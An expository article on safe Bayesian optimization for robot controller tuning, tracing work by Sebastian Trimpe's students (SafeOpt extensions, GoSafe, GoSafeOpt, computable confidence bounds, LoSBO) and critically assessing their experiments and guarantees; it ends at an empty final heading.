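# Sebastian Trimpe's students and their influence on safe learning-based control

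## The research group and the problem it works on

In learning-based control, a machine uses data from its own operation to improve the rule that steers it. That rule, called the controller, turns sensor readings into motor commands, often many times a second, in a feedback loop. A car that keeps its distance from the car ahead uses such a loop, and so does a robot balancing a rod. Nearly every controller has a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, and controller tuning means choosing them so that the machine performs well. Engineers mostly do this by trial and error on the machine itself. A program can take over the trials, but some settings make the machine unstable, and one bad trial may break it.

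"Safe" has a narrow meaning in this work. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) describes the task as tuning a ready-made controller while it runs on the real machine, where the tuner should try only safe parameter values. A value is safe if some measured quantity does not cross a limit during the trial. The limit can be physical, such as a maximum rate of rotation, or a minimum level of performance. It applies to every trial during learning, including those whose settings will not be used again. The definition does not cover hazards that nobody has specified as limits.

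Marco-Valle's thesis, *Bayesian Optimization in Robot Learning* (2020), gives the industrial case for automating tuning. Many control loops in factories perform poorly because nobody retunes them as the hardware wears, and technicians are often told to stop once a loop is "good enough", according to surveys that were fifteen to thirty years old when the thesis appeared. Standard reinforcement learning, in which a program improves over a very large number of attempts, suits robots poorly because the hardware can deteriorate or break along the way. An automatic tuning method for robots therefore has to work with few trials and address the dangerous ones.

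### Trimpe and the students

According to the biography *Sebastian Trimpe* from IEEE CSS, a professional society of control engineers, Trimpe earned a doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2013, working with Raffaello D'Andrea, and later led a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. Since May 2020 Trimpe has headed the Institute for Data Science in Mechanical Engineering at RWTH Aachen University. Trimpe calls the programme "machine learning for machines", according to *Sebastian Trimpe appointed full professor at RWTH Aachen University*, an announcement from Cyber Valley, the research consortium that hosted the Max Planck group. The group moved to Aachen over the following year, which is why several of its doctorates span two or three institutions.

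Alonso Marco (Marco-Valle on the thesis) worked most directly on tuning. Marco joined the Max Planck Institute in January 2016, with Philipp Hennig as co-supervisor, and defended the thesis at Tübingen in July 2020. Hennig had co-written Entropy Search, a rule that picks the experiment that should reveal the most about where the best setting lies. The thesis begins with automatic tuning of a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller design that trades tracking error against control effort. Marco then tries to reduce the number of experiments by adding simulations and by building the mathematics of the regulator into the statistical model. The last part covers failures, which Marco argues should not be forbidden outright. A tuner that is never allowed to fail can explore only near settings already believed to be safe, and it needs a stable controller to begin with, which Marco calls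 an impractical assumption in real robotics. Failures also provide information about what to avoid. Marco's compromise is to allow a fixed number of failures. That is reasonable for a cheap laboratory rig but much less so for a machine that breaks on the first mistake, so the disagreement with strictly safe methods is largely about how much damage a failure does.

Alexander von Rohr, who co-wrote the work on the failure budget with Marco, started a doctorate at the Max Planck Institute and moved to Aachen with Trimpe. *Probabilistic optimization for the control of dynamical systems* (von Rohr, 2024) describes a tuner that improves a controller by local steps, choosing experiments that sharpen its estimate of which direction leads to better performance. Paul Brunzema, whose master's thesis von Rohr and Trimpe supervised, began a doctorate under Trimpe in March 2022. The current interests listed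 on Brunzema's page, *Paul Brunzema*, include tuning with many parameters and tuning when the best setting drifts over time.

Two other students studied when a machine should learn. Friedrich Solowjow, a mathematician by training, joined as a doctoral student in 2018. *Event-triggered Learning* (Solowjow, 2022) addresses a conflict between control and learning. A good controller keeps the machine close to where it should be, but a machine that barely moves produces little data worth learning from, and gathering better data means disturbing it. Solowjow's answer, event-triggered learning, is to update a model only when a statistical test shows that it no longer fits the data. Dominik Baumann held a joint position at the Max Planck Institute and KTH in Stockholm, where Karl H. Johansson was the second supervisor, and defended in December 2020. *Learning and Control Strategies for Cyber-physical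 Systems* (Baumann, 2020) deals mainly with machines that share a wireless network, and proves that they stay stable despite delays and lost messages. It also presents a trigger for learning and a method for finding out which variables in a control system cause changes in which others. The link to safety is looser in these two theses, because although a machine that learns less often has fewer occasions for a bad experiment, neither thesis is chiefly about keeping each experiment within a limit.

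Christian Fiedler came to the subject from theory. Fiedler began at the Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart, co-supervised by Carsten Scherer, a specialist in robust control (designing controllers that tolerate errors in the model of the machine). Since January 2021 Fiedler has worked mainly in Aachen, with further advice from Michael Herty. The thesis, *Contributions to Kernel Methods in Systems and Control* (Fiedler, 2025), examines how far one can trust a statistical model's uncertainty estimates. Johanna Menn, also at the Aachen institute, worked with Fiedler on parts of it. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) apply this line of work to vehicles, working with engineers from the supplier ZF.

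### Choosing the next experiment

Most of this work uses Bayesian optimization. A simple example is a cart that has to hold its position on a rail. Its one adjustable number, the gain, sets how hard the motor pushes back for each centimetre of error. The cart drifts if the gain is too low and oscillates violently if it is too high. Each trial runs the cart for a few seconds at one gain and records a score, where higher is better. The score is an unknown function f of the gain.

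A Gaussian process is a statistical model of such an unknown function. It gives a prediction, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, at every gain. It treats the scores at different gains as correlated random variables, and a formula called the kernel sets the strength of the correlation. Usually the scores at neighbouring gains are strongly correlated, and the correlation falls towards zero as the gains get further apart.

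Suppose that before any trial the model has μ = 0 and σ = 1 everywhere, that the correlation between two gains a distance d apart is ρ = exp(−d²/2), and that measurement noise is negligible. The first trial, at gain 2, scores 1.5. The model's prediction at any other gain is then μ = 1.5ρ, and its uncertainty is σ = √(1 − ρ²). At gain 2.5 that comes to a prediction of 1.32 with an uncertainty of 0.47. At gain 5 the prediction is almost 0 and the uncertainty almost 1, so the trial has taught the model next to nothing about that region. With n noisy trials the same reasoning takes a matrix form:

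μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(a)

Here y lists the scores so far, K holds the kernel's value for every pair of gains already tried, k(a) holds its value between the new gain a and each gain already tried, I is the identity matrix, and s² is the noise variance.

Bayesian optimization uses this model to choose the next experiment. The program fits the model to the trials so far, computes the most promising gain, runs the cart at that gain, adds the score to the data and repeats. Trials take more time and effort than computing, so extensive computation between trials is worthwhile. One widely used rule, which Srinivas, Krause, Kakade and Seeger published in 2010, picks the gain with the highest value of μ + βσ, where the confidence factor β sets the width of the band around the model's prediction. With β = 2, the rule picks a gain of about 3 or about 1, which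 rank equally because a single trial doesn't show whether a higher or lower gain is better. The predicted score at either gain is only 0.91, but the top of the band reaches 2.5.

The rule is efficient because it tests settings where the model is uncertain, but this also makes it dangerous. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) points out that the informative trials typically lie far from the original controller, so unstable settings and failures often come early in the search.

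### SafeOpt

The SafeOpt algorithm added a safety limit to this loop. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues at Caltech and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). Andreas Krause was the senior machine-learning researcher on the team. The user supplies a threshold h and at least one setting already known to be safe. A setting x is safe if f(x) ≥ h. Since f is unknown, the algorithm adds a setting to the safe set only if the lower edge of the band, μ − βσ, is at least h.

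In the cart example, h = 0. After the first trial, the lower edge is above zero for gains between about 1.33 and 2.67. At gain 3, which the ordinary rule would pick, the lower edge is −0.68, so SafeOpt will not try it yet.

Next, SafeOpt picks a setting to try from inside the safe set. The candidates are settings that could turn out to be the best, because the top of their band lies above the highest lower edge of any band in the set, and settings where a good result might bring new ones into the safe set. SafeOpt tries the candidate with the widest band. On the cart, this is a gain at the border, say 2.67. If that trial scores 1.8, the safe set extends to about 3.5, so one trial has made gain 3 available. Most of the early trials are at the border, and later ones concentrate on the best region.

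The original version had a stricter rule for expanding the safe set. It required a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast f can change as the setting changes. A new setting x′ counts as safe if, for some setting x already in the safe set, the lower edge at x minus L times the distance from x to x′ is still above h. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L for their robot experiments because it was one more number to tune, and determined the safe set directly from the Gaussian process, as in the cart example.

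Sui and colleagues also proved a theorem that assumes f satisfies the Lipschitz limit, its RKHS norm (a measure of its complexity relative to the chosen kernel) stays below a known bound, and β follows a prescribed formula. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe. With the same probability, the search ends after a finite number of trials, within a chosen tolerance of the best setting it could safely reach. SafeOpt will never reach a better gain if it lies beyond a band of unsafe ones.

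They tested the algorithm on synthetic functions, a database of film ratings, and recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad stimulation pattern is often painful, but not on robots. For the films, the safety threshold was the average rating. Starting from *Return of the Jedi*, which one user had given top marks, the ordinary rule first recommended a film that user had rated below the threshold (*So I Married an Axe Murderer*) on its fourth try. SafeOpt's first four recommendations all met the threshold. Across the whole data set, SafeOpt did make unsafe choices, though very rarely. These don't contradict the theorem, because real ratings need not satisfy its assumptions, but they show that the safety guarantee depends on the model.

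### The first flights

In work presented at the 2016 robotics conference ICRA, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause tested SafeOpt on a real robot, a small quadrotor called the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The drone had to move one metre sideways and settle within five seconds. Two gains needed tuning, one acting on position error and the other on velocity. The drone's on-board controller was proprietary, so there was no accurate model from which to calculate good values. Berkenkamp and colleagues considered 10,000 combinations of gains, deliberately including some that were certain to cause a crash. The starting pair was stable but sluggish, and no trial was supposed to perform much worse than it.

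The algorithm ran 30 experiments with β = 2. None fell below the limit, and the final controller was fast and smooth. The ordinary rule would have first tried a pair of positive gains that make the drone unstable. The demonstration is convincing, but 30 experiments are too few to measure the risk well. A method that failed independently on one trial in twenty would still complete 30 without a failure about a fifth of the time.

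In the longer follow-up, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) switched to a nonlinear controller and scored it on tracking error alone. When that score was also the only safety limit, the search moved towards aggressive settings that tracked well but amplified sensor noise, a danger the limit did not capture, and the run ended in a serious crash. To fix this, they let the user set several limits separately from the score, each with its own model. With the drone's rotation capped at 0.5 radians per second, the search stopped short of the dangerous region. They then had the drone fly circles and raised its speed from 1 to 1.8 metres per second without breaking the limits.

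They also acknowledged that the β the theory prescribes can be too conservative to use in practice, and that fixing it at a constant such as 2 roughly controls the chance of failure in each trial rather than over the whole run.

SafeOpt came from outside Trimpe's group. Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause developed it, and Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause first used it on a robot. Their robot paper appeared at the same 2016 conference as Marco's paper on tuning the linear quadratic regulator. Berkenkamp and colleagues list Marco's work among the uses of Bayesian optimization in robotics that do not explicitly treat safety as a requirement. Other groups had already been using Bayesian optimization to tune walking machines since 2007. Marco gave an invited talk to Krause's group in September 2016, according to his institute profile, *Alonso Marco Valle*, and a joint paper followed in 2017. From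 then on, Trimpe's students extended SafeOpt, tested it on other hardware and, in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and Kreisköther, 2024), questioned whether its guarantee holds in practice.

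## Laboratory experiments on robots

The group's first tuning experiments did not use SafeOpt. Controllers failed often during the search, and the team stopped the machine each time.

### A robot arm balancing a pole

In *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*, Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016) had a seven-joint robot arm balance a pole hinged to its hand by moving the hand back and forth. A linear quadratic regulator gets its gains from a standard formula, which uses a simplified model of the machine and weights that set how much each type of error and the motor effort count. Marco's program tuned the weights and kept the formula, so every candidate controller stabilised the simplified model, although it could still fail on the real arm. Each two-minute trial received a score that combined tracking error and motor effort, with lower scores being better.

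With two weights to tune, the team ran five initial trials and then 20 chosen by Entropy Search. The cost fell by about 32%, from 1.12 to 0.76. They then attached a pole twice as long without updating the model. The controller computed from that model was unstable, but another 20 trials produced one that balanced the pole well. With four weights, the search took 46 trials to find a controller about 32% better than the best two-weight controller for the long pole, and four more trials brought no improvement.

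The four-weight search produced unstable controllers throughout. When the arm exceeded a limit on acceleration or hand position, the team stopped the trial and recorded a fixed, high cost. They accepted these failures because stopping the arm at those limits did no harm. They compared the tuned controllers only with the initial ones, and conceded that a person could probably have done the two-weight tuning by hand. They also had to restart the four-weight search twice to adjust its settings, including the cost assigned to failures. Still, the experiment showed that a tuner could improve a complicated robot's controller in one or two hours of balancing.

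*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) names this experiment and Berkenkamp's quadrotor flights as the first uses of Bayesian optimization in classical continuous control. It credits Berkenkamp's team with bringing safe Bayesian optimization to the field. Trimpe and Schoellig co-wrote the survey, so it isn't an independent judgement, but the 2016 paper divides the credit similarly.

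### Joint work with Krause's group

The Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems had already helped to fund the arm experiment. It also supported the 2017 paper that Marco, Hennig, Schaal and Trimpe wrote with Berkenkamp and Krause from ETH and Schoellig from Toronto.

Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual vs. Real*, wanted to replace some real trials with simulations. Simulations are cheap but inaccurate, so the tuner needs to know how far to trust them. The method splits the real cost J of a setting θ into two parts:

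J(θ) = J_sim(θ) + J_err(θ)

J_sim is the cost in simulation, and J_err is the simulator's error. Each has its own Gaussian process. The correlation between two trials always includes the simulation part, but includes the error part only if both trials are real. A simulation therefore reduces the uncertainty about J_sim but not about J_err, whereas a real trial provides information about their sum. If the simulator is poor, J_err accounts for most of the uncertainty and simulations soon stop being useful.

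To choose the next experiment, the program estimates how much each option would reduce its uncertainty about which setting is best. It divides that gain by the effort, which the team set at 1 second for a simulation and 30 seconds for a real trial. The program therefore picks a real trial only when it expects to gain more than 30 times as much information as from the best simulation. It can switch back and forth between the two, whereas the usual practice is to train in simulation first and then move to the robot.

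The team tested this on a cart-pole, a motorised cart that balances a rod, with two parameters to tune. Over ten runs each, the new method averaged 2.7 real trials and 11.9 simulations, and ordinary Entropy Search averaged 3.5 real trials. By the team's own measure of effort, that is about 93 seconds against 105, a small saving. The difference in reliability was larger, as Entropy Search failed to find a stabilising controller in four of its ten runs, while the new method always found one. But the results of such short searches depend heavily on when they stop, and some of the failed runs might have succeeded with a few more trials.

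Simulations ruled out some unstable settings at no risk to the cart, but real trials could still be unstable. When the cart exceeded its limits, the program switched to a mediocre but stable controller, which also kept the rod upright between trials. This let the search run without anyone resetting the machine. GoSafe, described below, makes a similar switch, but before the system reaches its limits.

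In their next joint experiment, Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe looked for controllers that would keep working after the machine changed (*Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, 2019). They tuned four gains on a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm that turns horizontally. Their program scored each controller on performance and on robustness, such as how far one could weaken the motor commands before the pendulum became unstable.

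They trained one controller per method on the real pendulum, with 70 rounds of tuning each, and tested each controller five times in each of four altered conditions. With 9 grams of extra mass, the controller tuned for performance alone failed every time, while the robust one never failed. A heavier and longer pendulum gave the same result. With 5 grams added, neither failed, but the robust controller scored worse when the team also added noise. With only one controller per method, luck could have strongly affected these results, but the robust controllers also did better in an experiment with five simulation-trained controllers per method. Tuning for robustness did not make learning safer, because the program could find a controller's margin only by testing it under conditions in which it might fail.

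### Making use of failures

Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020) developed a rule for using a limited number of allowed failures during learning, in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*. Marco's approach of allowing some failures suits machines such as an industrial drill, where it may be worth breaking a few bits to learn how to drill faster.

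The program adjusts a required probability of success between 0.01 and 0.99. The requirement gradually falls while trials succeed, and falls faster when many permitted failures remain relative to the trials left. Each failure raises it by 1/B of the distance to 0.99 (measured on a transformed scale), where B is the number of permitted failures left. With a budget of 15, the first failure moves it a fourteenth of the way, and a failure that leaves only one in the budget moves it almost all the way. When the requirement is at or below one half, the tuner may jump to settings far from any known to be safe. After the last permitted failure, the requirement stays at 0.99, so later trials can still carry a risk of up to 1% by the model's estimate, and the method can exceed its failure budget.

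The team did not test this method on a robot. In simulation, the method tuned four gains of a cart-pole controller over 100 trials, with a budget of 15 failures. Over ten repetitions, it found better controllers than two standard methods that ignore the budget. In a ten-parameter mathematical test with a budget of 10 failures, it completed 28 safe trials on average, compared with 15 and 16 for the same two methods.

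A related problem is what the group calls a crash constraint, a limit that ends the trial when the robot exceeds it, so the tuner receives no data except that the trial failed. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020), Marco, Baumann and colleagues taught Solo, a light four-legged robot, to jump as high as possible. Higher jumps draw more current. If the motors draw too much, the voltage drops, the control boards shut the motors down and the robot crashes on landing. Nobody knew the exact limit beforehand, and a failed jump returned no measurement of height or current.

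The usual remedy is to invent a bad score for failures, as Marco had done on the robot arm, but choosing that score takes expert knowledge. The new method leaves failures out of the model for jump height and uses a second Gaussian process for the current. After a successful jump, this second model receives the measured current, which must have been below the unknown limit c. After a failure, it receives only the information that the value was above c. The program estimates c from both kinds of data. The probability that a new setting will succeed is then

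Φ((c − μ) / σ)

where μ and σ are the predicted current and its uncertainty, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If c is 112 amperes and the model predicts 104 with an uncertainty of 4, for example, the probability is about 98%. The search multiplies this probability by the expected improvement in height.

Marco's team tuned four gains in a single search of 50 trials. Ten trials failed, all in the same high-gain corner of the search space. The best jump came on trial 26, with gains close to those that failed, and averaged 0.784 metres over ten repetitions. It drew 104 amperes, while the program estimated the current limit at 112 amperes.

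An earlier publication on the same robot had reported 0.65 metres after considerable manual tuning. Marco and colleagues call the difference a 34% improvement, which is correct only if measured from the robot's resting height of 0.25 metres. The gain in total height is 21%. They did not run another automatic tuner on the robot, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new treatment of failures.

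The team compared tuners on mathematical test functions. On a two-parameter function, all of SafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 79% for the crash-constraint method. But SafeOpt never left the safe region where it started, so it missed better settings elsewhere. With six or ten parameters, it needed too much computation for the team to obtain results.

### GoSafe: switching to a backup controller

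SafeOpt cannot cross a band of unsafe settings. Suppose a machine is safe at gains from 1 to 4, oscillates violently between 4 and 6, and is safe again above 6. SafeOpt can gradually raise the gain to 4, but trials there provide little information about gains above 6, and it is not allowed to test the unsafe gains in between. If the best gain is 7, SafeOpt will never find it.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) got around this by intervening during a trial. SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event that is either safe or unsafe, but a trial takes time, so a computer can monitor the robot's state (its positions and speeds) and switch to a backup controller before anything breaks. The backup must be safe from the state the robot is in at that moment, so GoSafe extends the safe set from controller settings to pairs of a setting and a starting state. A pair is safe if the controller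 with that setting, starting from that state, never violates a limit.

GoSafe begins with an ordinary SafeOpt search from the machine's usual starting state. When that search finds nothing more, GoSafe starts trials from other states too, still using only pairs of state and setting that it has classified as safe. This stage maps the states for which it has a backup. GoSafe then searches globally, trying settings that it cannot certify in advance. If the machine reaches the border of the mapped region during such a trial, GoSafe switches to a backup for that state. If the trial finishes without a switch, the new setting is safe, and SafeOpt can explore the region around it. As the map grows, GoSafe may also retry settings whose trials it interrupted, because those trials might have succeeded.

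Baumann and colleagues proved that, with high probability, no trial violates a limit. Like SafeOpt's proof, theirs needs an initial safe setting and a known bound on the RKHS norm. It also needs Lipschitz constants for changes in both the state and the settings, and a computer that monitors the state continuously. Finding the best controller requires the further assumption that the machine stays inside the mapped region while that controller runs. Otherwise GoSafe interrupts the controller every time and never measures its performance.

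The GoSafe paper reports an experiment on a Furuta pendulum with two gains to tune. The researchers fixed β at 3, ran 20 trials of SafeOpt and 100 of mapping, and then searched globally. They ended the mapping after a set number of trials to save time, although the proof of optimality assumes that mapping continues until the map cannot grow further. GoSafe interrupted most of the global trials, but one eventually revealed a second safe region, where SafeOpt found a slightly better controller than in the first. The researchers ran the whole procedure several times, and the pole never fell.

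For comparison, the team ran expected improvement with constraints, a method that steers away from likely failures but permits them. In two runs it found a similar optimum after 28 and 18 trials, with 10 and 7 failures. The difference in speed is only partly due to the safety rule, because the team had also set this method's model to assume that results vary ten times more gradually with the gains, so that it would explore faster.

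GoSafe's extra trials brought very little benefit on this pendulum, because a fallen pole does no damage and the second optimum was only slightly better. On a fragile robot, each of the rival method's 17 failures could have required a repair. The experiment is more useful as a test of the backup mechanism, which worked on a fast, unstable machine with only 50 measurements a second.

Most of the GoSafe team came from Trimpe's group. Turchetta was the only author from ETH, but the software extended the original SafeOpt code, which was written there.

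### GoSafeOpt on a robot arm

GoSafe's mapping stage doesn't scale because it divides the possible states into a grid, which has a million points with just ten values for each of six quantities. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removed this stage. Four of the paper's six authors, including Krause, were at ETH. Trimpe was in Aachen, and Baumann had moved to Aalto and Uppsala.

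GoSafeOpt relies on the Markov property, which means that what the robot does next depends on its current state and controller, not on how it got there. A controller that completes a safe trial is therefore a valid backup from every state the robot passed through. GoSafeOpt records those states during the ordinary SafeOpt search, so it collects backups without extra trials.

During a global trial, the program compares the robot's current state with the recorded ones. It lets the trial continue only if, for some recorded state,

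ℓ ≥ L (d + Ξ)

Here ℓ is the safety margin the model guarantees for the backup controller, d is the distance to the recorded state, Ξ is the furthest the robot can move between two measurements, and L is the Lipschitz constant. If the backup keeps at least 5 centimetres from a wall, L is 1 and Ξ is 1 centimetre, the robot may stray up to 4 centimetres from the recorded state. If it strays further, the program switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin. The user has to know L and Ξ in advance, and the method works only for limits that apply at each moment, such as distance from a wall, not for limits that accumulate over a trial, such as total energy use.

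The team used GoSafeOpt to tune three stiffness parameters on a seven-joint Franka arm as the arm followed a path near a wall. They did three runs of 50 trials each with GoSafeOpt and with SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt for larger numbers of parameters. Neither method had a failure, and GoSafeOpt found the better controller. Its controller also tracked the path more closely than the manufacturer's settings, but two of the three parameters ended at the upper limit of the search range, so better values may lie outside it. The team could not show that this task had separate safe regions, so the runs support the claim that global search helps but don't confirm that the search crossed an unsafe gap.

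The team tested GoSafeOpt in simulation, where they could check every region with a grid. In a two-parameter task, it reached a separate safe region that SafeOpt missed and came very close to the true optimum. Over 20 runs of 200 trials, about one trial in a thousand was unsafe. All the unsafe trials happened during local search, and the team thinks SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the same region. In a four-parameter task, GoSafeOpt had no failures, while expected improvement with constraints performed about as well but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run.

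The 150 trials on the real arm show that the backup switch works with real sensors and motors, but they are weak evidence about rare failures. If the trials were independent, 150 without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. But the trials were not independent, since each choice depended on earlier results, and the team had chosen the algorithm's settings using a simulator and further careful experiments on the arm. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind the guarantee are hard to verify in practice. A new robot without a good simulator would be a harder test.

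The methods are also hard to compare, because almost every experiment used a different machine, task and competing method. This problem extends well beyond Trimpe's group. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization to tune controllers on real hardware, and found that the field still lacks standard test problems. They have started a shared collection of tuning tasks, called TuneControl, and invited other researchers to add to it.

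## Theory: when the safety guarantee holds

GoSafe and GoSafeOpt build on SafeOpt's safety proof, and all three guarantees depend on the width of the band around the model's prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function must lie between μ − βσ and μ + βσ at every setting and after every trial. If it dips below the band, the algorithm can mistake a dangerous setting for a safe one. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues argued that this guarantee does not hold in practice, because programmers replace the β in the proof with a constant and the correct β depends on a number engineers don't know how to obtain. Trimpe co-wrote both this critique and GoSafe, so the group was criticising its own experiments as well as other people's.

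### The confidence factor

Most current analyses of SafeOpt use a formula that Chowdhury and Gopalan published in 2017:

β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

B is an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, and R measures the size of the noise. The maximum information gain, γ, is the most that this number of trials could have revealed about the function. It is hard to compute and grows with every trial. The resulting band is often so wide that the algorithm cannot explore, so Berkenkamp's team used a constant value of 2 on the quadrotor, and the GoSafeOpt team used 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation that used the value from the proof.

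The theorem in the GoSafe paper requires the user to compute β from B, the noise and the information gain. For the pendulum experiment, Baumann and colleagues fixed β at 3 instead of computing it and gave no value for B, so the theorem doesn't explain why the pole never fell. The formula for β starts with B and only adds to it, so a band three standard deviations wide on each side could satisfy the theorem only if B were below 3. (The paper also writes the band as √β times σ, in which case a β of 3 gives only 1.7 standard deviations.)

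To test whether the shortcut matters, Fiedler's team generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each set, and checked whether the whole function lay inside the band for β = 2. On average, the function left the band somewhere in 27% of cases, but this rate varied greatly between functions. The test was hard because the measurements covered only a quarter of the interval on which the team checked the band.

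A faulty band causes harm only if the algorithm acts on it, so the team also ran SafeOpt itself. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average, which made a sizable share of the settings unsafe, and gave SafeOpt a safe starting point and a correct Lipschitz constant. With β = 2, about 4% of runs tried at least one unsafe setting. On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs did.

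The tests show that a fixed β can fail often even when the rest of the model is correct, but these rates do not carry over to robots. The researchers chose the norm of 10, and the score function of a real machine may have a smaller or larger norm. They also tested the original SafeOpt, whereas Berkenkamp's quadrotor used the version that does not need a Lipschitz constant.

### Bounds that a program can compute

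Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, had already found a way around γ. A tuner needs the band only after it has collected its data, so the formula need not allow for all the data it might have collected. They replaced γ with a quantity computed from the actual trials:

β = B + R √(ln det(K + λI) − 2 ln δ)

K is the matrix of kernel values between the settings already tried, and λ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance that the model assumes. In tests on functions of norm 2 with 50 measurements each, β was 4.2 for a δ of 10% and 4.9 for a δ of 0.01%, and the band contained the whole function every time. Those values are not far above the constants in common use, but they depend heavily on the low norm. Making δ a thousand times smaller adds only 0.7 to β, while each extra unit of norm adds 1, so β has to be above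 10 for the functions of norm 10 in the later tests.

The bound also depends on the user choosing the right kernel. A kernel's length scale sets how far apart two settings must be before the model treats their scores as unrelated. Fiedler and colleagues proved that, for the most common kernel, the bound still holds if the chosen length scale is too short. This guarantee does not extend to length scales that are too long. When the model's length scale was 2.5 times the true one and δ was 1%, the band failed more often than it should have for 6 of 50 functions. They also derived a second band that tolerates errors in the kernel, and it contained every function. But its average width was about 95, for functions whose values stay between −2 and 2, which is so wide that SafeOpt could never add a setting to the safe set.

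In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues introduced Real-β-SafeOpt, a version of SafeOpt with a computable β. They used a slightly tighter formula that follows from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, which was more than ten years old and rarely used by machine-learning researchers. No run tried an unsafe setting when they supplied the true norm and the correct kernel, but violations returned when they made the length scale four times too long. It is unclear how often, because the rate they report for all runs (12.57%) cannot be higher than the rate for the worst function (9.43%).

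### The RKHS norm

Real-β-SafeOpt still needs B, and the cart example shows why B is hard to find. In that example, the kernel sets the correlation between gains 2 and 2.5 at 0.88. A score function that equals 1 at both gains can have a norm as low as 1.03, but one that drops from 1 to −1 between them must have a norm of at least 4.1, because it changes so much between two highly correlated gains. Measurements can therefore give a lower bound on the norm but not the upper bound B, because the function may dip sharply between any two gains that the tuner has tried.

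Prior knowledge doesn't help much either. Fiedler's team reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, including one that treats it as a kind of energy that is higher for functions that oscillate rapidly, and found none that lets an engineer get a number for B from what they know about a machine.

Guessing B is risky whether the guess is too low or too high. When the team set B to 2.5 instead of 10, SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 13.4% of runs on the worst function, although δ was 1%. When they set it to 20, every run was safe, but 68% never got started. A user also cannot tune B by trial and error on the machine, because that could cause the accidents SafeOpt is supposed to prevent.

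### Relying on a Lipschitz constant

The team's answer was Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It still uses a Gaussian process to decide which experiments look useful, but no longer to decide which are safe. For safety it needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement error. If a trial at setting x gives the result y, the true value there is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L for each unit of distance. Another setting x′ is therefore safe if

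y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two settings and h is the safety threshold. Every trial thus certifies all settings within a radius of (y − E − h)/L.

Suppose the cart scores 2 at gain 2, with E = 0.5, h = 0 and L = 3. The safe radius is 1.5/3 = 0.5, so LoSBO may try gains from 1.5 to 2.5. If the user wrongly believes that L is 1.5, the radius doubles to 1 and LoSBO may try gains up to 3. But the true score at gain 2 could be as low as 1.5 and fall by 3 per unit of gain. It would then reach zero at gain 2.5 and −1.5 at gain 3, so every gain above 2.5 and up to 3 would be unsafe.

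If L and E are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The argument is well known in system identification, the field that builds models of machines from measurements, and Fiedler and colleagues credit it to earlier work there. Their contribution was to separate safety from exploration in SafeOpt, so a user of LoSBO can change β or the kernel at any time without affecting safety.

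The table gives averages over 100 functions of norm 10. Final performance is the function's value at the algorithm's best setting, on a scale where the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

| Algorithm | Runs with an unsafe trial | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
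| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO, β = 2 | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

LoSBO's perfect safety record was certain in advance because the team calculated L from the test functions, which nobody can do with a real machine. The performance results are more informative. LoSBO found better settings than Real-β-SafeOpt, even when the latter had the correct norm, because it could explore aggressively with β = 2. It did so even though the team had set E to twice the true noise limit. Fiedler and colleagues let the user decide whether to use this wider margin. Without it, a safe setting near the threshold can produce a reading below the threshold and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop.

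LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's other guarantee, that the search will come close to the best setting it can safely reach, because that part of the proof no longer works. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO can get stuck in contrived cases, although they never saw it happen. They also developed LoS-GP-UCB, a variant for machines with more parameters. LoSBO and SafeOpt both divide the settings into a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. LoS-GP-UCB needs no grid because it searches the certified region around each past trial separately. The team ran it on a test function with ten parameters.

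### Replies and alternatives

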